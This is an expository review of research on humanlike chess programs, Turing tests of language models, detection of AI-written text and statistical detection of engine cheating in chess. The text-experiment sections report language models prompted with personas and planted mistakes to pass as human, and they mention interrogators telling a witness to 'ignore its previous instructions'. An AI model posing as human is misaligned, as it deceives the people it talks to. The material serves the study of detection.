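Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program named Allie on 91 million online games to predict a person's moves, thinking times and resignations. Its predicted thinking times correlated with real ones at 0.70, though they tended to be too short. It resigned in 86.4 per cent of the positions where the human player had resigned, and in 0.1 per cent of the others. One version searches further ahead in positions where it predicts that a person would think for longer. That version's playing strength stayed within 49 rating points of its opponents' on average, from beginner to grandmaster level.

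Allie's resignations may be less humanlike outside the setting where it learned them. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) compared Allie with their own program, which follows written instructions about how to play. They scored how well each program predicted resignations, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Allie's score fell from 0.64 on Lichess games to 0.09 on games that people had played face to face. Their own program scored 0.73 and 0.66, but the comparison between the two is imperfect because they did not receive the same information.

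Most work on humanlike chess has aimed at predicting moves. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared several programs on the same 884,049 positions from online blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes.

| Program | Year | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the version nearest the player's rating | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2, a single model for all ratings | 2024 | 52.0% |
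| Allie, without search | 2024 | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

Maia-3 uses the seven preceding positions and both players' ratings, whereas the original Maia in this comparison used only the current position. Another successor, Maia4All (2025), adapts to an individual player from a few games. Monroe and colleagues also used the Maia-3 design in Leela, an engine built for strength. Leela gained more than 100 rating points and beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The same kind of network can therefore learn to play like an amateur or far better than any human, depending on the games it learns from.

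People often disagree about what to play, so when a program has a match rate of 57 per cent, the other 43 per cent of its moves can still look human. Suppose that in one position 60 per cent of players choose one move and 40 per cent choose another. A program that always plays the more popular move matches a randomly chosen player 60 per cent of the time, while one that varies its choice exactly as people do matches only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), although its play is more human. The measure also treats all mismatches alike, whether the program has picked a common alternative or a move that nobody would consider. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) found a similar limitation when further training on individuals' games raised Maia-2's average accuracy by only 0.5 per cent, and concluded that move accuracy is a limited guide to style.

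Comments from Allie's opponents also show why average agreement with human moves can mislead. Players repeatedly complained of blunders late in the game, yet Allie matched human moves more often as games went on. Both observations could be correct, because one terrible move can decide a game without changing the average much. But the players knew they were facing a program, which may have influenced what they noticed. Zhang and colleagues suggested a proper Turing test as future work, and Siu and Istead relied entirely on recorded games. The Delft experiment tested people who didn't know what they were playing, but it used the original Maia.

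### The Delft experiment

The 24 participants were 23 men and one woman, aged 14 to 59, with an average online blitz rating of 1564. Each played eight games, two against each of the four opponents, in an order that varied between participants. The human opponent was always the same amateur, rated about 1136. Eisma and colleagues paired him with the version of Maia trained on games by players rated around 1100.

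The researchers removed several clues that had nothing to do with the choice of move. An engine can answer a difficult position in less than a second, so an experimenter entered every opponent's moves at intervals of about ten seconds. Because strong engines follow known openings precisely and weak ones can open strangely, each game began after nine moves by each side, from a different, roughly equal position taken from a grandmaster's games. The participant always played White, and each side had five minutes on the clock.

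Participants thought aloud as they played. They were told to work out whether the opponent was a human or an engine, rather than to win. They knew that the proportion of engines might vary, but not that they would face engines in three games out of four. After each game they gave a verdict, rated how humanlike the moves were and said how confident they felt. The table combines the verdicts with results from Koerts's thesis, which covers the same games.

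| Opponent | Verdict "engine" | Points participants scored | Humanlikeness of moves (1 to 7) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 of 48 | 36 of 48 | 5.2 | baseline |
| Maia | 15 of 48 | 32.5 of 48 | 5.0 | 0.06 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 30 of 48 | 13.5 of 48 | 3.6 | 0.87 |
| Full Stockfish | 36 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 3.2 | 1.22 |

The sensitivities (d′) in the last column are calculated from the verdicts. Calling the human an engine is a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 14/48, or 0.29, and z(0.29) is about −0.55. For full Stockfish, the hit rate is 36/48, or 0.75, and z(0.75) is about 0.67. Subtracting the false-alarm z-score from the hit z-score gives a d′ of 1.22. The same calculation gives 0.87 for weakened Stockfish (0.32 + 0.55) and 0.06 for Maia (−0.49 + 0.55).

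In a side-by-side comparison with the human, a judge with these sensitivities would pick out full Stockfish, the world's strongest engine, only about 81 per cent of the time, weakened Stockfish 73 per cent and Maia 52 per cent.

The share of correct verdicts would be misleading. Participants were right in 115 of 192 games, or 60 per cent, but they would have been right in 75 per cent if they had always answered "engine". They gave that answer in only half of their games, perhaps because they expected to face about as many people as engines.

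Participants did not seem to notice when they were guessing. They could hardly tell Maia from a person, but they could usually tell full Stockfish from one. Yet their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.0 after games against Maia and 5.4 after games against full Stockfish.

### One blunder, two verdicts

After each game, participants could describe what had revealed the opponent's identity. Eisma and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to summarise these comments, without indicating whether the opponent was a human or an engine. The summaries are less reliable than the comments, but they show a consistent disagreement about mistakes.

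Participants who took Maia for a person mentioned lost pieces and missed checkmates. Those who recognised weakened Stockfish as an engine also mentioned missed checkmates, as well as strange blunders and seemingly random moves. But others took weakened Stockfish for a person because it missed checkmates, which they thought a computer would never do. Simple mistakes also led some participants to decide that the real human was a weak engine.

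Participants held these conflicting theories before the first game. When the researchers asked how they would recognise an engine, one said that engines often avoid "dumb" mistakes, while another expected weird moves that would make no sense to a human. An earlier study that de Winter co-authored found the same kind of disagreement about a self-driving car. Some observers thought hard braking showed that a person was driving, because they expected a computer to always drive defensively, while others thought it showed a computer whose sensors had detected the obstacle late.

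Participants found the weakened engine's mistakes odd. Koerts used a language model to count the sentences in which they described something unexpected or illogical, and found an average of 6.4 for weakened Stockfish, compared with 3.7 for the human, 3.9 for Maia and 4.0 for full Stockfish. Yet participants took weakened Stockfish for a person in 18 of 48 games. They seem to have been fooled at least partly because they did not always connect the evidence they noticed with a machine.

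Participants may also have misjudged the quality of the moves. In 12 games they took full-strength Stockfish for a person, and the summary of their comments mentions "less optimal moves". Since the engine was far stronger than any of them, some of these supposed errors were probably good moves that they did not understand. Only six comments were available for this group, so the evidence is weak. But a player who cannot tell a deep move from a bad one will struggle to spot errors as well as to identify the opponent.

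### How much 48 games can show

Koerts found no significant difference between the verdicts on Maia and those on the human opponent (p = 0.82). This is consistent with Maia being indistinguishable from the human, but does not establish it, because a test with so few games could easily have missed a moderate difference. Treating all the games as independent gives a 95 per cent interval for Maia's d′ from about −0.5 to 0.6. At the top of that range, a judge would pick out Maia in about two out of three side-by-side comparisons.

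Even this interval is rough. The 48 verdicts on each opponent are not independent, because they come from 24 people who each played it twice. Participants also differed in how readily they suspected an engine, and pooling their verdicts tends to make d′ too low. All three sensitivities also depend on the same 48 games against a single amateur. If he happened to play unusually like a machine, every program would seem harder to detect than it would if compared with another person.

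Like any judge's score, the verdicts can suggest only a lower limit for T, the total variation distance between Maia's play and the human's. Here that limit is about 0.02. A statistical detector with thousands of games could find differences that no opponent would notice in 20 moves.

Eisma and colleagues also found that stronger players tended to take Maia for a human more often, with a correlation of 0.38 between their ratings and their verdicts. They suggest that these players were better at recognising humanlike moves but did not realise that an engine could play them. This is plausible, but with 24 participants the correlation is not statistically significant, and the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. If expertise did help people recognise human moves, stronger players should also have identified the real human more often, but they tended to do so slightly less often,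 with a correlation of −0.12.

### Strength or style?

The more points an opponent took from the participants, the more often they called it an engine. They could have produced a similar pattern by ignoring style and answering "engine" whenever they were losing badly. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Koerts had tried to set weakened Stockfish to roughly the human opponent's level, but the scores suggest that it was much stronger. Under the Elo formula, the scores put Stockfish about 350 points above the human opponent and Maia only about 60 points above him. These estimates are crude because participants varied widely in strength and winning was not their task.

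Maia and the human were similar in strength, so comparing them is the fairest test of style. The comparison between the two versions of Stockfish is weaker evidence. Participants rated the weakened version's strength at 4.5 out of 7, closer to the human's 3.7 than to full Stockfish's 6.3, yet they called it an engine nearly as often as full Stockfish. Together with the remarks about illogical moves, this suggests that its odd errors helped participants identify it as an engine, even if its strength did too.

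The experiment also had no strong human opponent. If participants had lost quickly to a grandmaster, they might have guessed "engine" as often as they did against Stockfish. In that case, the d′ of 1.22 would mainly measure the difference between a very strong player and an amateur. Eisma and colleagues recommend matching the ratings of participants, human opponents and engines in future experiments. Adding human opponents of several strengths would also show how much participants relied on the score.

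Despite these weaknesses, the experiment shows that a chess program can pass as human without playing well. The opponent that participants most often identified as an engine was nearly unbeatable, while Maia passed as human about as often as the real person did and lost about two thirds of the points. Maia's makers designed it to reproduce amateur play, so its losses are not a malfunction. But someone who wanted a strong chess program and chose the most humanlike one would have ended up with a weaker player.

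### Nobody was looking for weaknesses

This experiment was not designed to test whether humanlike play can hide failures that no person would make. It asked participants to identify their opponents, but not to look for their weaknesses. A player who suspected that an opponent mishandled a certain kind of position had little chance to check, because the next game began from a new position, usually against a different opponent, and nothing indicated when an earlier opponent had returned.

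The format also ruled out long endings, because an opponent with five minutes who spent ten seconds on each move could make only about 30 moves before running out of time. Participants also won most of their games against Maia, so they had few chances to see its trouble converting won games. Those who did see Maia miss a win might not have suspected a machine, since participants gave missed wins as one reason for answering "human".

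## Experiments on telling machines from people in text and on video

People are not reliable judges of whether a text came from a person or a machine. In recent experiments their accuracy has ranged from well below chance to nearly perfect, depending on the program's instructions, the kind of text and the reader's experience. Readers have more clues than a chess player facing a hidden opponent, who can learn only from the moves. They can also consider tone, spelling, opinions and the speed of each reply, and in a live conversation they can ask another question.

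### A live test with two witnesses

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) at the University of California San Diego ran the imitation game in its standard form. An interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a program, and had five minutes to question both before choosing which was human. The 126 students and 158 online participants took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned. They played 1,023 games, and a typical conversation was only eight messages long.

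The language models received one of two prompts. The short prompt stated that the model was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and it included useful facts such as recent news. The long prompt also described the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included the 1960s program ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent.

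| Program | Students who chose it as the human | Online participants who chose it | Overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.9 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.2 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.5 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 1.1 |

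The sensitivities (d′) in the last column are calculated from the overall shares with the forced-choice formula. Against GPT-4.5 with a persona, interrogators identified the human 27 per cent of the time, far below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast. The negative d′ means that they responded to a real difference between the witnesses but mistook which one was human. If all their verdicts were reversed, 73 per cent would be correct, so the conversations did contain information about which witness was human.

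Jones and Bergen concede that if people pick a program as the human more often than they pick a real person, the two are in one sense distinguishable. They suggest that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a program can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. The human witnesses might have done as well if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

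Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Students recognised GPT-4.5 as a machine more often than expected by chance, while the online participants' results were consistent with guessing. The persona consisted of instructions on how to behave and added no abilities, so the same system could pass or fail the test while its competence at other tasks stayed the same.

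In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the models won by making mistakes like a person's, not by showing how much they knew. Turing had expected programmers to plant such mistakes. The interrogators' reasons suggest that appearing ignorant helps a program seem human when judges treat ignorance as a sign of humanity. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, and one interrogator chose a witness because an error made it "feel more human".

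Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. These tactics were rare, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether they worked or whether skilful interrogators happened to use them. Some people took ELIZA for a human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

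To check whether five minutes was too short, the researchers repeated the test with 205 new participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Conversations were nearly three times as long, but interrogators still could not recognise the two language models as machines.

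### Asking questions and reading transcripts

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell machines from humans by reading conversations they took no part in. The 500 transcripts came from an earlier experiment in which each interrogator had questioned a single witness, and 109 students read 50 transcripts each. The original interrogators had been right 64.8 per cent of the time, but the readers were right only 48.6 per cent of the time. Readers judged the best GPT-4 program to be human in 78 per cent of its transcripts, but judged real people to be human in only 58 per cent of theirs.

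The readers and interrogators came from different populations, which could explain part of the gap. But the readers identified people and ELIZA about as well as the interrogators did, and were worse only at identifying the language models. This suggests that being unable to ask their own questions put them at a disadvantage. Readers also did worse on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues point out that interrogators could stop as soon as they felt sure, so the short transcripts may have contained the most revealing exchanges.

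*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) reports 25,650 small tests on older models. The 1,126 judges saw one answer at a time and decided whether it came from a person or a machine. The language tasks were image captions, word associations and conversations. The vision tasks were naming objects, estimating an image's main colour and predicting where people look. The judges labelled 46 per cent of machine-written captions as machine-written, but also 33 per cent of human ones, which gives a d′ of 0.34. Their d′ was the same for conversations and 0.13 for word associations.

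A simple classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, did much better than people on the captions. It used only a numerical representation of the wording, without the picture. It recognised 83 per cent of machine captions and mislabelled 28 per cent of human ones, for a d′ of about 1.5. The classifiers beat people on most of the tasks, although people were better at judging the colour estimates.

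Judges in a live version of the conversation test questioned a person and GPT-3.5 together and identified the person every time. But they had clues beyond the answers to their questions. The human witnesses typed on phones, the program's replies differed in length and timing, and its replies to questions about politics sometimes identified it as an AI. The San Diego interrogators could also ask whatever they liked, yet they did worse than chance against a newer model with a persona. A question helps the judge only if it would get different answers from a person and the program, and the judge knows which answer to expect from each.

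### AI teammates without a warning

Interrogators in a Turing test know that one witness is a machine. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested people who had no such warning. Participants joined groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion in which they ranked items for winter survival, debated a moral dilemma about self-driving cars or invented a film plot. In some groups, one or two members were AI agents that had ordinary names and were instructed to write casually, with occasional imperfections. Afterwards, each participant labelled both teammates as human, AI or "not sure".

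The 786 participants made 1,572 judgements, labelling 31.7 per cent of AI teammates and 27.6 per cent of human ones as AI. This gives a d′ of 0.117, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.007 to 0.257, which just includes zero. Even at the top of that range, a judge would pick out the AI in only 57 per cent of side-by-side comparisons. The experiment therefore sets a much tighter upper limit on how well people could tell AI from human teammates than the small chess experiment did on how well its judges could tell machine from human.

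Participants were also clearly reluctant to answer "AI". Their criterion, the natural logarithm of β divided by d′, was about 0.54, where β is the ratio of likelihoods at the threshold and d′ is sensitivity. Yan and colleagues describe the leaning towards "human" as slight because β was 1.065, but β stays close to 1 when sensitivity is near zero, even if the leaning is strong. Part of the reluctance comes from the 16 per cent of "not sure" answers, which count here as not reporting an AI. The reluctance was reasonable, since nobody had told the participants to expect a machine.

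A statistical model distinguished the same AI and human teammates almost perfectly. The researchers measured each teammate's wording and timing, trained the model on some groups and tested it on others. Given one AI and one human teammate, it gave the AI the higher score 98.3 per cent of the time. In groups of two people and one AI, it identified the AI in 95.3 per cent of cases, against a third by guessing. Leaving out response times made almost no difference. The model learned from labelled examples, which the participants did not have, so its accuracy shows that the conversations contained signs of which teammate was the AI, but not that an untrained reader should have recognised them.

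The participants relied on other clues, and their comments associated AI with quick replies, repetition, scripted-sounding language and disagreement. But in the mixed groups, reply speed did not reliably distinguish AIs from people after accounting for other features, and across the whole experiment slower replies were a sign of an AI. Participants also took conversational language as a sign of a person, when it was one of the strongest signs of an AI. The agents had a more positive tone, a wider vocabulary and fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", which a reader is unlikely to count.

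The participants did pick up a little of the information. On seven-point scales, they rated the AI teammates as slightly less humanlike than the human ones (5.1 against 5.4) and slightly less trustworthy (5.2 against 5.5). Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they barely affected the verdicts.

Yan and colleagues also conclude that participants were uniformly poor at detection, with no skilled minority. Their data cannot establish this because each person judged only two teammates. With so few judgments, an individual's score depends mostly on chance, and skilled judges are hard to distinguish from lucky ones.

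### People and GPT-5 judge the same answers

Zhao and colleagues also compared human verdicts with the information in the text, but they gave a language model the same task too. They used eight short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding from a psychological test. People and GPT-4 had each explained in writing what a character was thinking or doing. The researchers kept only the correct explanations and paired each one from GPT-4 with a human one about the same story, making 119 pairs. They later made 120 pairs with GPT-5.

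Each of 3,824 participants judged one pair of answers, knowing that a person had written one and an AI the other. Half had to identify the AI's answer, and the rest the person's. The researchers showed every pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first answer could not raise accuracy. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that included their own answers, under the same instructions.

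The researchers' feature model predicts a text's source from traits such as length and punctuation. Here it used 12 features and based its predictions on the differences within each pair.

| Judge and task | GPT-4 pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature model, accuracy | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| People finding the AI text, d′ | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People finding the human text, d′ | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| GPT model finding the AI text, d′ | 0.79 | 2.09 |
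| GPT model finding the human text, d′ | −1.11 | 2.01 |

These sensitivities are not directly comparable with those from the other experiments, because Zhao and colleagues did not divide d′ by the square root of two, the usual practice for forced choice. They also calculated d′ for each pair from only eight judgements per task and applied a correction that limits it to about 2.56. On this scale GPT-5 came close to the maximum, while people looking for the human text did only slightly better than guessing.

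Human scores fell partly because the texts had changed. GPT-4's answers had been noticeably longer than people's, but GPT-5's were not. The feature model could still identify the source of most GPT-5 pairs from denser punctuation and rarer typing errors. People made little use of those features and still gave considerable weight to length, perhaps because they had learned what AI text looks like from earlier models.

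The difference between the two tasks also points to a failure of readout. Finding the AI's answer is logically equivalent to finding the person's, since identifying one identifies the other. Participants in both tasks saw the same GPT-5 pairs, yet those looking for the AI did considerably better. The instruction must have changed what participants looked for or how they interpreted it.

GPT-5 did not receive labelled examples either, so a judge could use the information without training on these pairs. It associated dense punctuation and redundancy with AI, and typing errors with people. Its explanations were less accurate than its choices. It reported treating greater detail and readability as signs of AI, but when choosing, it treated both as signs of a person. People described how they used the features more accurately than GPT-5 did.

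It is unclear whether the readable differences would remain if someone tried to hide them. Nobody asked GPT-5 to imitate a person in these answers, and a prompt could request typing errors and lighter punctuation. The experiment also used only eight stories, and GPT-5 judged only its own writing, which may have helped it.

In other experiments, language models were poor judges. GPT-4 was right only 36 per cent of the time on the San Diego transcripts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave four newer commercial models short German chat messages, some written by students and some by AI. None of the four identified more than 16 per cent of the AI messages as AI, even though GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written them. Much of this was due to a strong tendency to answer "human". When Laubrock ranked the messages by the models' confidence, Claude Opus 4.6's ranking put an AI message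 above a human one in 69 to 90 per cent of pairs, depending on the prompt.

Laubrock also examined the internal states of six openly available models. Simple classifiers could determine a text's source from these states, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Models, like people, can therefore fail to use information they have when they give an answer. In a separate experiment on the same German messages, human readers' judgements put AI and human messages in the right order 82 per cent of the time.

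### Does experience help?

The best evidence that people can recognize AI-written text comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). Readers labeled 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated and explained each decision. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and some had been paraphrased or rewritten to sound more human. Five readers who often used language models for writing, but had no special training or feedback, got only one article wrong by majority vote and outperformed most of the automatic detectors tested.

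A majority vote is more accurate than a typical voter when the voters make different mistakes. If five readers were each right 93 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would misjudge about one article in 300. So the readers need not have been nearly perfect individually to produce this result, although at 93 per cent they would still be far better than the participants in the chat experiments.

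Those experiments found little or no benefit from experience. In San Diego, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy in either the short or the long games. Rathi and colleagues also found no significant relation among transcript readers. In Yan and colleagues' groups, knowledge of AI correlated only 0.075 with sensitivity, which could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's text and made better use of punctuation and typing errors, but had no advantage when the task was to find the human text.

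The null results are limited evidence against skill. Each person made only two or four judgements, which is too few to measure individual ability well, and the resulting noise makes any real relation with experience look smaller. The measures of experience were also broad. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may never look closely at how it writes, while someone who edits its drafts will see the same phrases repeatedly.

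Russell's readers also had whole articles to judge, while a San Diego interrogator had a few short messages from a program playing a slangy young person. Russell and colleagues found that the experts relied heavily on particular words, and a short chat gives a model fewer chances to use them. Writing regularly with language models probably teaches some people to recognise machine prose in longer texts, but no one has shown that this skill carries over to brief conversations with a model prompted to pass as human.

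Practice may also help readers tell machines from people. In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, students became more accurate as they worked through their 50 transcripts, even though nobody told them which answers were right. Many said they had stopped looking for formal language and begun to suspect forced slang and excessive informality.

Recognising that a machine wrote a text does not establish whether the text is correct. A reader may spot a phrase that chatbots often use and conclude that a chatbot wrote an article about medicine, but still not know whether the dose it recommends is safe.

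### Humanlike movement and successful action

*Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people and programs on video and recorded whether the programs succeeded. The programs controlled a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen or move a ball. The researchers trained three programs with the standard learning methods IQL, SAC and RLPD. They trained three more with the same methods but restricted them to short sequences of movement learned from human demonstrations. A seventh program only imitated the demonstrations.

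Nineteen evaluators watched pairs of videos and chose the more humanlike one. The table shows their choices alongside the success rates, averaged over the four tasks.

| Controller | Comparisons in which evaluators found it more humanlike | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 74% | 100% |
| RLPD with human movements | 71% | 52% |
| IQL with human movements | 61% | 39% |
| SAC with human movements | 61% | 28% |
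| Simple imitation | 43% | 11% |
| RLPD | 38% | 68% |
| IQL | 38% | 14% |
| SAC | 14% | 19% |

Plain RLPD was the most successful program at opening the door, doing so in 96 per cent of attempts, but it ranked below simple imitation, which failed almost nine times in ten. RLPD pressed the handle with the back of its hand, which evaluators found rude or glitchy. In the hammer task, IQL and SAC with human movements scored 0.92 and 0.91 on a measure where 1 means as close to human movement as people are to one another. Neither ever completed the task, while plain RLPD always did.

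Human movements raised the average success of IQL and SAC but lowered that of RLPD. The 71 per cent in the table is an inflated measure of how well the best imitator passed as human, because most of its comparisons were with other programs. When Guo and colleagues paired it with a person, evaluators chose it 39 per cent of the time. There were only 19 evaluators, so small differences in the ranking mean little, but the gap between plain RLPD's success and how human it looked is large.

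The evaluators compared how humanlike the movements looked and were not asked whether the nail went in. The text experiments also measured whether judges thought they were dealing with a person or a machine, and in some of them errors could have little effect on the results. Zhao and colleagues removed every incorrect AI answer before the test began. In Zhang and colleagues' caption test, the model GIT scored higher than the model BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP passed as human more often. None of these experiments directly measures competence or whether judges can recognise incompetence. To test whether judges can recognise it, an experimenter has to show them wrong answers and ask which ones are wrong.

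## Statistical detection of engine moves in chess

A chess player is unlikely to notice that an opponent is secretly using an engine. In the Delft experiment, participants took full-strength Stockfish for a person in a quarter of their games, even though it chose every move. A cheater may use an engine for only some moves. Analysts can do better than opponents by collecting many of a player's moves and comparing them with a statistical model of how people play. This is an identity judgement in which moves that are too good are the evidence for a machine.

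The best-known model originated in a dispute at the 2006 world championship match, where Veselin Topalov claimed that Vladimir Kramnik was consulting a chess program on trips to the bathroom. Kramnik won the match and later cleared his name. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Ken Regan ’81* recounts that no statistical test for such help existed, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master, began to build one. In *Littlewood's Law* (2013), Regan described the aim as testing whether a player's moves agree "too closely" with those of strong programs. The test needs only a record of the moves, so nobody has to watch the player.

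### From engine valuations to a z-score

An engine first values the possible moves in a position. The model then uses the gaps between these values to estimate how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each move. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) gives the equations of an early version:

u_i = (x_i / s)^c

p_i = p_1^(e^(u_i))

Here x_i is how much worse move i is than the best move, scaled down when one side is already well ahead, and p_1 is the probability that the player chooses the best move. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, which determines p_1. The parameters s and c, which Regan calls "sensitivity" and "consistency", describe the player. A lower s makes slightly inferior moves less likely, and a higher c makes large mistakes rarer. These parameters are unrelated to the d′ and c of signal detection theory.

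Suppose a position has three reasonable moves, and the second and third are worse than the best by 0.025 and 0.10 of a pawn. If s is 0.10 and c is 0.5, both invented values, the model gives the three moves probabilities of 51, 33 and 16 per cent. For a stronger player with an s of 0.05, the probabilities are 57, 32 and 10 per cent. Even the stronger player would often choose a different move from the engine, and the weaker one would match it about half the time.

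Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* fitted s and c to tournament games by people of varying strength. The later version in Regan's *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (2024) adds a third parameter, related to depth of thinking, and relies on in-person games from 2010 to 2019. Maia also predicts human moves, but it learned to do so directly from positions, while Regan's model uses no information about chess beyond the engine's valuations.

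The next step is to compare expected with observed agreement. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the comparison as

z = (M − Σr_i) / √(Σr_i(1 − r_i))

where M is the number of times the player chose the engine's first choice, and r_i is the modelled probability of doing so in position i. The top line is the excess over expectation. The bottom line is the standard deviation, or how much the count would typically vary by chance.

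Suppose a hypothetical player rated about 2100 has made 250 moves in nine games. In 50 positions the best move is fairly obvious, and the model gives the player a 90 per cent chance of finding it. In the other 200 the chance is 40 per cent. The expected number of matches is 45 + 80 = 125, and the standard deviation is √(4.5 + 48), or about 7.2. If the player matches the engine 158 times, the excess is 33 and z is about 4.55. Moves within a game are not fully independent, so Regan lowers z-scores by 10 to 15 per cent, according to his slides *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022). Lowering this one by 12 per cent gives an adjusted z of about 4.0.

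If the nine games were alike, each would give an adjusted z of about 1.3, and roughly one honest game in eleven would score at least that high. Pooling the games works because the excess grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

The *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) of FIDE, the international chess federation, approve only Regan's method. The method combines three tests into one z-score: the number of moves that match the engine's first choice, the number that are equal to the best move in value, and the average size of the player's errors.

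### Why raw agreement misleads

A high rate of agreement with an engine may only mean that the best moves were easy to find. In 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to Hans Niemann and then accused him of cheating. Niemann matched the engine on 71 per cent of his moves in that game, about ten percentage points more than a player of Carlsen's class usually would. But Regan told The Spectrum, a student newspaper at his university, that the model projected 69 per cent agreement for the positions in the game.

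A player's rating has a fairly small effect on how often their moves agree with an engine's. *Prof. Regan’s statistical system* (2025) gives an expected agreement rate of 39 per cent for a player rated 1400 and 61 per cent for one rated 2800. An ordinary player who faces a run of forcing positions can therefore match the engine as often as a champion does.

People who check a suspect's games at home can also inflate the count of matching moves. An engine's top move often changes as it calculates, and an accuser may count a match if the player's move was on top at any point. An accuser may also notice a sequence of matching moves and test only that sequence. Regan avoids both errors by running the engine in a fixed way and, by default, including every move from turn 9 to turn 60.

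He also works in two stages. A quick screening compares players with broad averages for their rating. A full test, which takes hours of computing per game, calculates expectations for the exact positions they faced. The full test most often shows that the positions were more clear-cut than usual, and a suspicious screening score then often falls back into the normal range.

### How a low rate of cheating raises the threshold

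An honest player has about a 1 in 31,574 chance of getting a z-score of 4 or more. The odds that a player with such a score cheated also depend on how common cheating is, so they are not simply 31,573 to 1. Regan estimates the rate of cheating at 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 for in-person chess and 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 online.

Suppose a million players are tested, and that 1 in 10,000 cheats in person and 1 in 50 online. Suppose also that the test catches 20 per cent of cheaters at a threshold of 4 and 10 per cent at a threshold of 5, two rates invented for this example.

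| Setting and threshold | Cheaters flagged | Honest players flagged | Chance that a flagged player cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, z = 4 | 20 of 100 | 32 | 39% |
| In person, z = 5 | 10 of 100 | 0.3 | 97% |
| Online, z = 4 | 4,000 of 20,000 | 31 | 99% |

A score of 4 is strong evidence of cheating online, but an in-person player with the same score is more likely innocent than guilty. Raising the in-person threshold to 5 removes nearly all the false accusations but misses half the cheaters the lower threshold would catch.

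Regan calculates the in-person odds of guilt at a z of 4 as about 3 to 1. He gets this by dividing 30,000 by 10,000, without accounting for the share of cheaters the test catches. He argues that this share does not matter, since a test that flags fewer cheaters would generally flag fewer honest players too. But if the model is well calibrated, a threshold of 4 flags 1 in 31,574 honest players, however few cheaters reach it. A test that catches fewer cheaters therefore leaves more doubt about each player it flags.

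When there is no other evidence, FIDE sets the threshold score at 5.00 for in-person chess and 4.25 for online chess. In disciplinary proceedings, a player who exceeds the threshold is presumed to have cheated unless they can rebut the presumption. With other evidence, a score of 2.50 can support a case, although about one honest player in 161 would reach it. Very few honest players carry a hidden phone, for example, so far fewer would have both the phone and the score than the score alone.

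Testing more players also produces more extreme scores by chance. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 individual results a year, so about three honest players a year should reach a z-score of 4, or four standard deviations above expectation. In 2023 Regan's screening gave a z-score of 5 to a player rated in the 1400s who had won only 4 points out of 9.

### An accusation based on a streak

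In November 2023 Kramnik, who had been the target of the 2006 accusation, publicly suggested that Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45.5 out of 46 in online blitz was too improbable for honest play. Turk and Polson call this the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an honest player would have such a streak with the chance that a player with such a streak is honest.

A winning streak is also less remarkable when the player has played many games in which it could have happened. A hypothetical player who wins 85 per cent of games has about a 1 in 190 chance of winning at least 45 of any particular 46. But 10,000 games contain 217 non-overlapping stretches of that length, so at least one such streak is more likely than not.

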